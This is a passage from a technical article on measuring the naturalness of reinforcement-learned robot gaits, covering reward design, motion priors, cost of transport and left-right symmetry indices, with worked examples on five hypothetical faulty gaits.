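# Measuring the Naturalness of Learned Gaits

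## What counts as a natural gait, and five gaits to test the metrics on

A gait is the repeating pattern of limb movements by which a legged animal or machine travels, such as a walk, a trot or a run. Engineers once programmed the gaits of legged robots largely by hand, but many now use reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. A robot trained this way can earn a high reward and still limp, shuffle, shake or slide. Such a gait is called degenerate because it satisfies the reward in a way the designers did not want. Naturalness metrics are numbers that should distinguish degenerate gaits from a good walk. They are based on energy use, left-right symmetry, the timing of foot contacts, smoothness, and distance from recorded human or animal movement.

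Most of these metrics use the gait cycle as their unit. A cycle runs from one contact of a foot to the next contact of the same foot. The foot is in stance while it is on the ground and in swing while it is in the air. A step runs from the contact of one foot to contact of the other, so a walking biped takes two steps per cycle. Cycles differ in duration, so researchers usually rescale them to a common length before averaging. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares recordings of 22 adults with the walking of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. It splits both into cycles at each contact of the right heel and rescales every cycle to run from 0% to 100%.

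### Why a reward for speed leaves the style open

The learned controller, or policy, maps what the body senses to motor commands. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues trained one for a four-legged robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022). Thirty times a second, their neural network takes in its own previous outputs, the body's orientation, and the joint angles and velocities. It returns a target angle for each joint, which a simple controller at the joint converts into torque. During training, a physics simulator computes the body's next movement and the reward function scores it. The learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make commands followed by a higher total reward more likely. The team ran 5,280 simulated environments in parallel and gathered about 4.2 years of simulated experience in 16 hours on one graphics processor.

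Whatever the designers want from the movement has to enter through that number. An influential early example is the reward that Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, gave a simulated humanoid with 21 actuated joint movements:

r = min(vₓ, v_max) − 0.005(vₓ² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

Here vₓ is forward speed, v_max is a cap usually set to 4 m/s, v_y is sideways speed, y is the distance from the centre of the track, and u is the vector of motor commands. The final 0.02 is a bonus for each time step without a fall. A body that moves straight down the middle at a steady 1.0 m/s receives 1 − 0.005 + 0.02 = 1.015 per time step, minus the deduction for motor effort, however its legs move. The formula has no term for left-right differences, the feet, or smoothness.

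Heess and colleagues tested whether varied terrain could produce jumping, crouching and turning without a special reward for each, and to a large extent it did. The humanoid gave the most trouble. It was prone to exploit redundancies in the task specification or get stuck in poor solutions, with what they called "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Runs that differed only in their random starting point produced different behaviours, some of which performed equally well, so reward alone could not distinguish them. The team also obtained visually pleasing gaits on every terrain. They judged the gaits by eye. In a companion article, *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments*, Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) wrote that behaviour that emerges from scratch can be very robust but often does not look human-like. They addressed this by imitating recorded human movement.

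Escontrela and colleagues measured a similar failure. When they rewarded their simulated robot only for following a commanded velocity, it moved by vibrating its legs at high speed against the ground. At all four test speeds, it kept closer to the command than a policy trained with recorded dog movement did (for example, 1.61 m/s against 1.52 m/s for a command of 1.6 m/s), but it used roughly five to thirteen times as much energy per unit of weight and distance. The researchers kept it in simulation because the motion was too violent for a real robot.

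Milder faults do appear on real robots. In *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025), a humanoid trained with the example method from Isaac Lab, a robot-training framework, had irregular gait cycles of about 0.12 to 0.37 s, compared with the designed 0.8 s.

Designers therefore add terms to the reward. The humanoid reward in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has nineteen terms, and only two describe the task of walking forward in a straight line. Others concern leg symmetry, foot clearance, foot slip and abrupt changes of command. *AgentWorld* (2025) includes a term that encourages the robot to lift its feet instead of dragging them. Each of these added terms is a crude naturalness metric, and a policy trained on it may learn to score well without walking naturally. Training on the task alone is still used mainly as a baseline,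 for example in *Predictive Style Matching* (2026).

### Learning from recorded movement

Instead of describing good movement in a formula, researchers can supply examples of it. Motion capture can provide these examples by recording the positions of points on a moving body over time, typically with cameras and markers. Escontrela and colleagues needed only 4.5 seconds of motion capture data from a German Shepherd that paced, trotted, cantered and turned.

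A recording of human motion does not fit a humanoid robot, because the two bodies differ in bone length, joint range, mass distribution and the way their joints produce force (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, *Retargeting Matters*, 2025). Retargeting converts the recording into a reference motion for the robot. A typical method pairs parts of the human body with parts of the robot, scales the human positions to the robot's size, and then solves for the joint angles that bring the robot's torso, hands and feet closest to those targets in each frame. Araújo and colleagues found reference motions with sliding feet, feet that sink into the floor, limbs that pass through each other and sudden jumps in velocity. One widely used method left the robot floating 30 cm or more above the ground in some sequences. A policy can therefore match its reference closely and reproduce a fault that no human walker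 has.

The most direct use of a reference motion is to reward the policy for copying it frame by frame. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, proposed something looser, the adversarial motion prior. A second neural network, the classifier, receives pairs of successive body states. Its training pushes its output D towards 1 for pairs from the recordings and towards −1 for pairs from the policy. In the version that Escontrela and colleagues used, the policy then earns a style reward of

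r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

which is 1 when the classifier takes the movement for a recording, 0.75 when D = 0, and 0 when D = −1. They weighted style at 0.65 and the velocity task at 0.35. The policy can then depart from any particular recording, for instance to follow a speed at which nobody filmed the dog, as long as its movement stays close to the recordings in character. The method remains in use: *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without it on gaits that include walking, running and goose-stepping.

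### Four meanings of "natural"

Peng and colleagues wrote that measuring naturalness quantitatively had been a fundamental challenge for character animation. They noted that rules of thumb such as symmetry, stability and low effort help but may not apply to every behaviour. Naturalness is hard to measure partly because the word covers at least four properties.

A gait may be natural in the sense that it uses little energy to cover a given distance. Animals change gait as they speed up, which keeps their energy use down, and Escontrela and colleagues' robot did the same, switching from a pace to a canter between 1 and 2 m/s.

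In the biomechanical sense, a gait is natural if its joint angles, joint torques and ground forces resemble those of a human or animal. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to simulated humans with muscles. It averages the hip, knee, ankle and ground-force curves over gait cycles, compares each average with a band from healthy walkers, and reports agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

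In the statistical sense, a gait is natural if it is typical of a collection of recorded movement. The adversarial motion prior uses this definition. Whether a gait counts as natural then depends on the collection, so an ordinary walk would count as unnatural if the recordings contained only goose-stepping.

Finally, a gait may simply look natural to observers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Motion Turing Test*, asked 30 people to rate a thousand five-second clips of humans and humanoid robots from 0 to 5. They first converted every figure to the same untextured body model, so that raters could tell robots from humans only by their movement.

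An ordinary healthy walk is natural in all four senses, so the differences between them are easy to miss. They become clear when a healthy person imitates a robot. Li and colleagues had volunteers do this, and their ratings partly overlapped with those of real robots; in some pairs of dance clips, the human and the robot scored almost the same. Human muscles and tendons produced all of the volunteers' movements, but such stiffness is rare in recordings of everyday movement, and observers rated it lower. A normal range based on healthy walkers would probably exclude it as well. Even the biomechanical metrics therefore tend to measure how close a gait is to normal human walking, which is only part of the range of human movement.

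The opposite case is a robot whose gait looks human but is powered differently. Feng and colleagues describe the motion of modern humanoid controllers as visually human-like, though this is their own impression. The hip and knee angles of their G1 did follow the human curves closely, with correlations typically above 0.8 at most speeds. But the robot's knees did far more of the propulsive work than human knees do, and its ankles pushed off weakly. The human subjects walked on a treadmill while the robot walked across a floor, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the shift of propulsion from ankle to knee.

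That shift also matters for energy use. A person's ankle stores energy in its tendon and releases it at push-off, whereas a robot with rigid motors has to generate the whole push. The gait that uses the least energy on such a robot may well be one that no human uses, so an efficient robot need not look human. A human-looking gait may also be inefficient. Li and colleagues tested the XPeng IRON humanoid separately from their main set, and raters gave it an average of 4.36, above the 3.92 for clips of people walking, but these ratings don't measure how much energy the robot used. A robot can also look human while its motion statistics differ from a person's. According to *I-Robot*, ordinary clothing is often enough to make a commercial humanoid indistinguishable from a person by eye, and the paper trains a classifier to tell the two apart from their sequences of poses.

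### Five test gaits

Testing a metric on a gait with one known fault shows whether the metric can detect that fault. The five gaits below are hypothetical. In each, a 50 kg biped moves at an average speed of 1.0 m/s. In the good walk used for comparison, the same biped takes two even steps per second, each 50 cm long, and its supporting foot stays fixed on the ground.

| Gait | Steps at 1.0 m/s | Fault |
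|---|---|---|
| Limp | Step times alternate between 0.4 s and 0.6 s | The two legs keep different time |
| Shuffle | 20 cm steps, five a second | The soles barely leave the ground |
| Hop | 50 cm hops, two a second | Both feet take off and land together |
| Glide | Two even steps a second | The joints move smoothly, but the supporting foot slides |
| Loop | One recorded human stride, repeated exactly | The stride never varies and stays the same at every speed |

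All five gaits would earn close to 1.015 per time step under the 2017 humanoid reward, before the deduction for effort. The four faulty gaits have different kinds of faults. The limp has the same average step time as the good walk, 0.5 s, so averaging over both legs hides it. The shuffle is even and regular, with a gait cycle of 0.4 s, slightly longer than the Isaac Lab humanoid's longest cycle. The hop would be natural for a kangaroo. The glide's fault is in how the foot interacts with the floor, and the joints may move exactly as they should.

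The loop is a difficult case because each of its strides, taken alone, is human. Its faults appear only over many strides or at other speeds. Suppose the recorded stride is one metre long and takes one second. At 1.5 m/s the loop completes the same movement in 0.67 s, whereas Feng and colleagues found that the peaks of human joint curves grow smoothly as people walk faster.

A useful metric should rank these gaits below the good walk, or it should at least be clear which of them the metric cannot detect. It should also be clear how the result depends on speed and body size. Feng and colleagues combined their measurements into one divergence score, where lower is better. For the same robot and controller, the score fell from 0.51 at 0.5 m/s to 0.29 at 1.5 m/s, so anyone who used it to compare a slow policy with a fast one could mistake a difference in speed for a difference in quality. Body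 size similarly affects quantities in metres or joules, since a short-legged robot takes shorter steps than an adult and a light one needs less energy.

It also matters whether a metric can be computed outside a simulator, which makes every force and position available. Feng and colleagues had joint angles, joint velocities and estimated torques from their robot, but neither motion capture nor foot-pressure data, so they inferred the phases of the gait from abrupt changes in the ankle angle. This substitute may be good enough to time the steps of the limp, but it would not measure how far the supporting foot slides in the glide.

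## Cost of transport

Heavier robots use more power, and so usually do faster ones. Cost of transport allows for both by dividing a body's power by its weight and speed:

COT = P / (mgv)

Here P is average power in watts, m is mass in kilograms, g is 9.81 m/s² and v is average forward speed. The units cancel, leaving a pure number. A value of 0.3 means that the energy spent on each metre of travel would lift the body 30 cm. The averages must cover complete gait cycles. When Escontrela and colleagues' robot cantered, its cost of transport spiked as the hind legs pushed off, then it dropped while the body was in the air, so a shorter sample would have given a value that was too high or too low. Even after dividing by speed, a gait's cost of transport varies with speed, so a fair comparison requires gaits at the same speed.

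### Which power to count

P can stand for three quantities. Metabolic power is the rate at which an animal burns energy, and physiologists estimate it from oxygen consumption. *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models* (Falisse, Serrancolí and colleagues, 2019) cites a measured value of 3.35 joules per kilogram and metre for human walking, or 0.34 after division by g. Electrical power is what a robot draws from its battery, including the heat lost in its motors and the consumption of its electronics. Mechanical power is the torque at each joint multiplied by the joint's angular velocity, summed over the joints. It is the easiest of the three to compute in a simulator because it needs no model of muscles or motors. It also leaves out most of the wasted energy, so comparing a robot's mechanical cost of transport with a person's metabolic cost makes the robot seem more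 efficient than it is.

Mechanical power has a sign. A joint produces power when it turns in the direction of its torque, as an ankle does at push-off, and absorbs power when it turns against its torque, as a knee does when it bends under a landing. Suppose the joints of a 50 kg body walking at 1.0 m/s produce 150 W on average and absorb 100 W. Since mgv is 490.5 W, the cost of transport depends on the treatment of the absorbed power as follows:

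| Absorbed power | Power counted | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted | 150 − 100 = 50 W | 0.10 |
| Ignored | 150 W | 0.31 |
| Added | 150 + 100 = 250 W | 0.51 |

Subtracting absorbed power is correct if the motors recover and reuse all the energy they absorb. Ignoring it assumes that braking uses no energy and recovers none. Adding it assumes that braking uses as much energy as pushing. Real motors and muscles fall between these cases, and researchers use all three conventions, often without saying which. The reported cost of transport for the same walk can therefore be five times as high in one paper as in another.

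### From economy to naturalness

According to one argument, a gait with a low cost of transport is probably natural, because animals choose gaits that use little energy, and a policy that minimizes energy under the same physics will find those gaits too.

There is good evidence that animals move in ways that save energy. People's preferred walking speed, step frequency, step width and arm swing all keep metabolic cost low, according to *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking*. The classic evidence on gait changes comes from horses. Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert recount in *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions* (2024) that Hoyt and Taylor proposed in 1981 that horses switch gaits to reduce energy expenditure as their speed changes. Hoyt and Taylor also briefly trained horses to walk and trot at speeds where the animals would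 normally have changed gait, and the cost rose steeply.

Farley and Taylor later found, however, that horses switch from a trot to a gallop when the peak forces on their muscles and bones reach a critical level, at a speed where galloping still uses more energy than trotting. Granatosky and colleagues studied nine species and found that irregularity in the stride predicted gait changes better than energy did. The steep energy curves from the horses may also partly reflect lack of practice, since Shafiee and colleagues obtained similar curves from a simulated robot by forcing it to use stride lengths for which its policy had not been optimized. The title of the walking study indicates that people will spend more energy overall to spare individual muscles. Animals evidently care about saving energy, but a natural gait need not be the one that uses the least.

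Even if every animal always used the gait with its lowest cost of transport, a low value would indicate naturalness only if unnatural gaits had higher values. Evolutionary history and habit do not constrain a learned policy, so training may find energy-efficient gaits that no animal uses.

### Gaits that emerged from saving energy

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested whether a policy would find animal gaits without any examples. Their robot was the Unitree A1, a four-legged machine of about 12 kg with twelve motors, and its reward per time step was

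r = −20|vₓ − v_target| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04 τ·q̇ + 20 v_target

The first three terms penalize deviation from the target speed, sideways movement and turning (ω is the turning rate). The last term is a bonus for staying upright. The energy term, τ·q̇, multiplies torque by angular velocity at each joint and adds the results with their signs, so absorbed power reduces the total. The formula has no terms for posture, foot clearance or the order in which the feet land.

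The team trained a separate policy in simulation for each of three target speeds. They compared these policies with a conventional controller that planned its forces using a model of the robot and followed a preset footfall pattern. The last column below converts the learned policies' energy use to cost of transport for a 12 kg robot.

| Target speed | Learned gait | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, preset | Cost of transport, learned |
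|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 J | 87.0 J | 0.26 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 J | 77.2 J | 0.35 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 J | 93.9 J | 0.77 |

In the walk, the feet landed one at a time, in the order right front, left rear, left front, right rear. In the trot, diagonal pairs landed together. In the bounce, the robot spent about half of each cycle in the air. The real A1 showed the same footfall patterns without further training. When the researchers removed the energy term, the robot tapped its feet at high frequency, much like the vibrating robot of Escontrela and colleagues. With the term, torque, foot slip and abrupt changes of command all fell during training, although the reward had no terms for them.

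The regular patterns became irregular on rough ground. Rocks cut leg swings short, and the contact pattern had no fixed period on planks that shifted underfoot. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis, because animals also move irregularly on such terrain. The irregularity is certainly a reason not to equate a natural gait with a regular one.

The "flat" terrain in training had gentle bumps, which weakens the case. When the team trained on perfectly flat ground with the same reward, all ten runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits, and the two that the paper illustrates are tilted. Saving energy was therefore not enough by itself. The bumps also made the robot lift its feet higher, which the reward does not encourage on a smooth floor.

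Fu and colleagues also liken the robot's bounce to a gallop and compare the robot with animals by Froude number, v²/(gh), where h is hip height. Animals of similar build but different size tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's bounce had a Froude number of 1.11, almost the same as the 1.10 at which sheep begin to canter or gallop. According to the paper's appendix, however, the robot galloped for only the first few seconds and then settled into a gait in which all four feet hit the ground at about the same time. *AllGaits* (Bellegarda, Shafiee and Ijspeert, 2024) lists this gait as a pronk, the stiff-legged jump of springboks and gazelles, which differs from the canter or gallop sheep use at that Froude number.

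### When pronking is cheapest

*Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Kotecha, Nair and Kolathaya, 2025) shows the difficulty more clearly. It measured four fixed gaits on a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot from the same maker: trotting, pronking, pacing (the two legs on one side move together) and bounding (the front pair and the hind pair alternate). The paper's own method continuously adjusts the timing between the legs as the robot moves.

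| Gait (speeds in m/s) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 1.09 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Pace | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Bound | 1.55 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| Pronk | 1.49 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Continuous adjustment | 0.918 | 0.771 | 0.822 | 0.914 |

Trotting had the lowest cost of transport of the fixed gaits at the two lower speeds. Pronking was slightly lower at 1.5 m/s, and at 2.0 m/s its cost of transport was 1.08, compared with 1.16 for trotting. If the robot's hips are about 30 cm above the ground, 2.0 m/s corresponds to a Froude number of about 1.4. According to figures that Fu and colleagues collected, a dog or a horse would still be trotting at that Froude number, and a sheep would have started to canter or gallop. If cost of transport were the measure of naturalness, the pronk would be the most natural of the four gaits at 2.0 m/s.

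The argument can still be defended. The gap is only 7%, and the table gives no spread between runs. The adjustable method used 15% less energy than the pronk at 2.0 m/s, so none of the fixed gaits was close to the lowest possible energy use. The way energy use is calculated may also favour the pronk. Kotecha and colleagues define cost of transport as |P|/(mgv), which leaves unclear whether the absolute value applies to each joint separately or to the sum over joints. In a pronk, all four legs push off together and brake together. If power absorbed on landing offsets power produced at take-off, the pronk appears to use much less energy than it would draw from a real battery.

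These replies leave open the idea that some animal gait might be optimal for the robot, but they don't help someone who has only a measured cost of transport tell whether the gait behind it is natural. For that, different methods would at least have to agree on which gait has the lowest cost, and they don't. Bellegarda and colleagues trained one policy to produce nine gaits on a simulated Go1, then tested each gait at 28 speeds with 100 combinations of body height, foot clearance and foot placement. Walking had the lowest cost up to 0.9 m/s, and pacing had the lowest from there to 3.0 m/s. They concluded that the robot's most efficient style resembles that of a giraffe, camel or elephant more than that of a dog or cat. On the A1, *Energetic Analysis on the Optimal Bounding Gaits of Quadrupedal Robots* (2023) found that a bound with two airborne phases per stride had a lower cost than pronking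 between 1.3 and 4.5 m/s, whereas in the table above pronking has a lower cost than bounding at every speed.

Gaits that look different can also have a similar cost of transport. In *16 Ways to Gallop*, Alqaham, Cheng and Gan (2025) computed optimal gallops for the A1 and found no fundamental difference in energy between the rotary and transverse gallops, which differ in the order the feet land. Energy use depended instead on how often the body left the ground. Gallops with no airborne phase used the least energy at lower speeds, and gallops with two used the least at higher speeds.

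### Energy as the only goal of human walking

A robot's body differs from any animal's, so the argument should also be tested on a body whose gait evolution did tune. Predictive simulations do this with a computer model of the human skeleton and muscles. An optimizer searches for the muscle commands that make the model walk while minimizing a chosen cost function, and researchers compare the result with measurements of real walkers. Effort or energy is the main goal in 73% of the optimization papers that *A PRISMA systematic review through time on predictive musculoskeletal simulations* covers.

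*The Cost of Leg Forces in Bipedal Locomotion* (Rebula and Kuo, 2015) shows that, in a very simple model, minimizing the mechanical work of the legs is enough to produce both walking and running, with the familiar two peaks of ground force in each walking step. But the peaks were much too high and abrupt until the cost function also penalized how fast the forces changed. With both terms, the model closely reproduced the force profile of human walking (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match).

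Veerkamp, Waterval and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating cost function criteria in predicting healthy gait*, tested how well minimizing energy use alone reproduces healthy gait in a more detailed body model. Their model moves in two dimensions and has 18 muscles driven by reflexes. They separately minimized metabolic cost of transport, muscle activity, head acceleration, and the rate of change of ground forces, and compared each resulting gait with that of ten healthy adults.

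Of the four criteria, cost of transport gave the closest match to measured joint angles (R² = 0.80). It also produced a plausible walking speed of 1.36 m/s, which was not set in advance. But it gave the worst match to the measured ground forces, with a large spike just after the foot landed. Its average R² across angles, forces, joint torques, joint powers and muscle signals was 0.49, below the 0.56 for minimizing foot impact. When the team combined all four criteria with a penalty for overextending the knee, the average rose to 0.72. Cost of transport had the largest weight in this combination and contributed 60% of the final score.

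A judge would rate the energy-minimizing gait highly on joint angles alone but reject it after looking at forces. The finding also fits the idea that a body must meet several demands at once, the largest of which is saving energy.

Three-dimensional models give much the same results. *Verification of a 3D Predictive Gait Simulation Framework* (Zheng, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, used the same four criteria and measured agreement by correlation. Cost of transport alone reached 0.67, the highest of any single criterion, and all four together reached 0.74. Fitting the model directly to the measurements gave only 0.78, so the combination was close to the model's limit. Some errors clearly did not come from the cost function, since the sideways angle of the hip ran almost opposite to the human curve even under direct fitting.

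Falisse and colleagues used 92 muscles and found that minimizing metabolic rate alone did not produce realistic walking. Their final cost function combined the squares of metabolic rate, muscle activity, joint acceleration and the passive torque from ligaments, plus a term for the arms. They then altered the terms one at a time:

- Without the energy term, the trunk swayed more and the steps became wider.
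- When they left the energy term in but did not square it, the trunk also swayed too much.
- Without the muscle activity term, several muscles worked unrealistically hard.
- The acceleration term kept the motion smooth and helped the optimizer reach a solution.
- The passive torque term kept the knee from bending backwards.

The full cost function gave a cost of transport of 3.55 joules per kilogram per metre, within the measured range. The simulated gait switched from walking to running at 2.23 m/s, slightly above the 1.89 to 2.16 m/s reported for people. But the simulated knee stayed too straight in the middle of stance. Raising the minimum muscle activity bent the knee more, as in real walkers, but increased the cost by over 40%, to 5.10. The authors suggest that people bend their knees partly for stability, which the cost function did not include.

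The added terms may not reveal much about why people walk as they do. Falisse and colleagues tuned the weights by hand until the walk looked right at one speed. *Benchmarking the predictive capability of human gait simulations*, which also set its weights by trial and error, warns of a considerable risk of overfitting and says its function is probably not what people minimize. The finding that minimizing energy alone produces a recognizable walk with clear faults is more robust, because it appeared in several models and doesn't depend on the choice of weights.

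### Does imitating an animal lower the cost?

If animal gaits are economical, a robot that imitates an animal should save energy even when it isn't explicitly trained to. Escontrela and colleagues trained an A1 robot with a motion prior from a German Shepherd. They compared it with two others, one whose reward had 13 hand-designed style terms and one with no style reward. Their cost of transport excludes absorbed power.

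| Commanded speed | Dog motion prior | Hand-designed style | No style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

Imitating a dog cut the robot's cost of transport by 21% to 32% compared with one hand-designed reward. Escontrela and colleagues think the policy probably picked up efficient habits that dogs evolved. This is plausible, but they did not compare it with a policy trained mainly to save energy, so some other style might use even less energy.

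Fu and colleagues used the same robot, but their results aren't directly comparable with those of Escontrela and colleagues. Fu and colleagues subtract absorbed power, while Escontrela and colleagues ignore it, and in the 50 kg example that choice alone changes the result by a factor of three. The energy-trained walking policy from Fu and colleagues had a cost of transport of about 0.26 at 0.35 m/s, and the dog-trained policy had 1.07 at 0.36 m/s. Because of the different calculations, this fourfold difference doesn't establish which robot would drain its battery first.

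Imitation seems to help humanoids too. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) trained a Unitree G1 for a while under forces equivalent to walking on a slope, then removed them. In simulation, this lowered the robot's mechanical cost of transport by 6.8% to 15.2%, or by 18.7% when combined with a motion prior for walking. On the real robot, the reduction was 16.3% with the prior and 4.5% without it, though the 4.5% was within the variation between trials. These results cast doubt on the assumption that a policy trained with an effort penalty will reach the most efficient gait, since ordinary training had not produced these reductions.

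### Why a machine's cheapest gait may differ

Some ways of saving energy when walking work for both people and robots. A straight leg carries weight with little torque at the knee, whether muscles or motors drive the joint. *ECO* (2026) minimized energy use on BRUCE, a humanoid robot, and obtained straight-kneed, heel-to-toe walking that nobody had prescribed. Bellegarda and colleagues likewise found that almost all their quadruped's gaits used the least energy with the body at its highest setting. This tendency can go too far, as in the human simulations, where the knees ended up straighter than a person's.

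Other energy losses depend on the hardware. A motor's heat grows roughly with the square of its torque, so a robot holding a deep crouch drains its battery even though its joints are still and do no mechanical work. Designers can account for this loss by minimizing torque squared. *An Approach for Generating Families of Energetically Optimal Gaits* (2023) names torque squared and positive mechanical work as the most common cost functions. Minimizing one can produce a different gait than minimizing the other on the same robot.

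Gearing also affects how much energy a movement takes. With a 10:1 reduction, a motor needs to produce only a tenth of the joint's torque and gives off about a hundredth of the heat it would without gears. But its rotor's inertia is multiplied by a hundred at the joint, and friction in the gears loses energy both when the motor drives the joint and when the joint drives the motor. High gearing therefore reduces the energy needed to bear weight and increases the energy needed to swing a leg back and forth quickly. The distribution of mass also affects energy use. The Go1's centre of mass lies slightly behind the middle of its body, and Bellegarda and colleagues found that it generally used less energy to walk with its feet placed behind the hips, which could not have been predicted from how animals walk.

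A robot with rigid legs also lacks tendons to store energy and return it at push-off. If tendons returned 60 of the 100 W that the joints of the 50 kg walker absorb, its muscles would need to supply 90 W instead of 150 W, and its cost of transport would fall from 0.31 to 0.18. Tendons save the most energy in bouncing gaits, in which the legs absorb and produce a lot of power in every stride.

This should make pronking inefficient for a robot with rigid legs, yet the A1 of Fu and colleagues learned to pronk. This is probably because their reward subtracts absorbed power, which treats every motor as a perfect spring that returns all the energy it absorbs on landing. A reward based on battery drain might well have led to a different gait at 1.5 m/s.

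Some natural gaits can remain optimal without tendons, though. Polet and Bertram (2019), in *An inelastic quadrupedal model discovers four-beat walking*, modelled a dog as two masses on a rigid trunk with massless legs and no springs. Minimizing work together with the rate of change of force produced a four-beat walk at low speeds and a trot at intermediate speeds. The choice between walking and trotting may therefore depend on little more than body proportions and speed. Leg mass, gearing and impact losses would then matter more for how the robot performs the gait.

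### Cost of transport on the five test gaits

The good walk here is the one from the example, which produces 150 W and absorbs 100 W at 1.0 m/s. Its cost of transport is 0.31 if we ignore the absorbed power.

A limp can easily go undetected in the cost of transport, which is calculated from the combined power of both legs. One leg producing 90 W and the other 60 W give the same value, 0.31, as two legs producing 75 W each. The value rises only if the limp's uneven timing wastes energy, and even then it can't be used to tell which leg is at fault.

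The shuffle saves energy by lifting the feet less but uses more to swing the legs. Bellegarda and colleagues found the lowest cost of transport at the smallest foot clearance they tried, 2 cm, at every speed and for every gait. But the shuffle takes five steps a second instead of two. At the same forward speed and with the same share of the cycle in the air, each swinging leg has to reach about the same speed, so the work of swinging the legs goes up about two and a half times. A robot with heavy legs would probably use more energy for the shuffle than for the good walk. One with very light legs might use less, and its cost of transport would then rank the degenerate gait as the better one.

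The hop's cost of transport depends heavily on how absorbed power is treated. If the body is in the air for 0.2 s of each half-second hop, it must leave the ground at 0.98 m/s upwards, which takes 24 J per hop, or 48 W. That alone contributes 0.10 to the cost if absorbed power is ignored and 0.20 if it is added. If absorbed power is subtracted and the joints do the braking, the landing cancels the take-off and the contribution is zero. The cost also depends on speed. In the comparison by Kotecha and colleagues, the four-legged counterpart of this gait cost more than a trot at 1.0 m/s and less at 2.0 m/s.

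The glide loses energy to friction. Suppose the supporting foot carries the full weight and slides at 0.1 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Friction then dissipates about 25 W, which the legs have to replace, and the cost of transport rises from 0.31 to 0.36. On a slippery floor with a coefficient of 0.1, the loss is 5 W and the cost of transport rises by only 0.01. The metric is therefore least sensitive to sliding on the surfaces where sliding is most likely. Calculating it also requires forces, so it can't be applied to an animation or video that records only positions.

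At 1.0 m/s the loop has the same cost as the human stride it repeats, and its lack of variation does not affect the average. At 1.5 m/s its joints make the same movement 1.5 times as fast. The torque needed to accelerate the legs grows with the square of that factor, to 2.25 times, and the power grows with the cube, to 3.4 times. Dividing power by the higher speed makes the cost of accelerating the legs 2.25 times as large, while the cost of supporting the body's weight stays roughly the same. A walker who adjusts stride length as well as pace can avoid some of that increase. The loop might therefore be detectable in a curve of cost against speed, if a similar curve for a good walk on the same body is available for comparison.

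## Left-right symmetry

Cost of transport adds up the power of both legs, so it may not reveal a limp. Symmetry measures compare the legs by combining the left and right values of one quantity, such as step time or peak knee angle, into a single number.

### Index, ratio and angle

The most widely used of these numbers, according to *Spatio-temporal gait parameters obtained from foot-worn inertial sensors are reliable*, is the symmetry index. Robinson, Herzog and Nigg used it in 1987 to measure how chiropractic treatment affected walking:

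SI = |X_L − X_R| / (0.5(X_L + X_R)) × 100%

Here X_L and X_R are the left and right values. An index of 0% means they are equal. For quantities that cannot be negative, the maximum is 200%, reached when one side is zero. In the limp, the step times of 0.4 s and 0.6 s differ by 0.2 s and average 0.5 s, which gives an index of 40%.

The result depends on the denominator. Dividing the limp's 0.2 s difference by the shorter step gives 50%, and dividing it by the longer step gives 33%. *Self-selected step length asymmetry is not explained by energy cost minimization* (Nguyen, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) divides by the sum of the two sides, which gives 20% for the same limp. Some versions also keep the sign of the difference to show which leg has the larger value.

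The symmetry ratio is X_R / X_L. It equals 1 for matching legs and 1.5 for the limp if the right step is the longer one. In *The Metabolic and Mechanical Costs of Step Asymmetry in Walking*, Ellis (2012) showed volunteers this ratio on a screen as they walked, because it is easy to understand and has a clear direction. However, Ellis reported the results as symmetry indices.

Zifchock, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *The symmetry angle*, proposed a measure that needs no reference value. Plot X_R on the horizontal axis and X_L on the vertical axis, and matching legs fall on the 45° line. The symmetry angle expresses how far the actual point lies from that line:

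SA = (45° − arctan(X_L / X_R)) / 90° × 100%

For the limp, arctan(0.4/0.6) is 33.7°, so the symmetry angle is 12.6%. Zifchock and colleagues found that their measure gave smaller values than the symmetry index but correlated very highly with it. Both results follow for positive quantities when the index uses the mean as its reference, because the size of the symmetry angle is then arctan(SI/2)/90°. The two measures therefore always rank gaits in the same order and differ only in scale.

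The result also depends on whether the index is computed for each stride or from averages over many strides. Suppose a perfectly even walker's step times vary randomly around 0.5 s with a standard deviation of 0.01 s. The average of the stride-by-stride indices is then about 2.3%, because the index uses absolute differences, which cannot cancel. Averaging the step times first removes this error, but it also gives 0% for a robot whose long step switches sides every stride. *A review of developments in gait asymmetry quantification* makes a similar objection to the symmetry angle, which uses the mean of each leg and ignores how much that leg varies.

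### Small values in the denominator

The symmetry index is 1.7% if the knees reach peak angles of 60° and 61°, but 67% if the ankles reach peak angles of 1° and 2°. Both differences are one degree, which an observer would be unlikely to notice.

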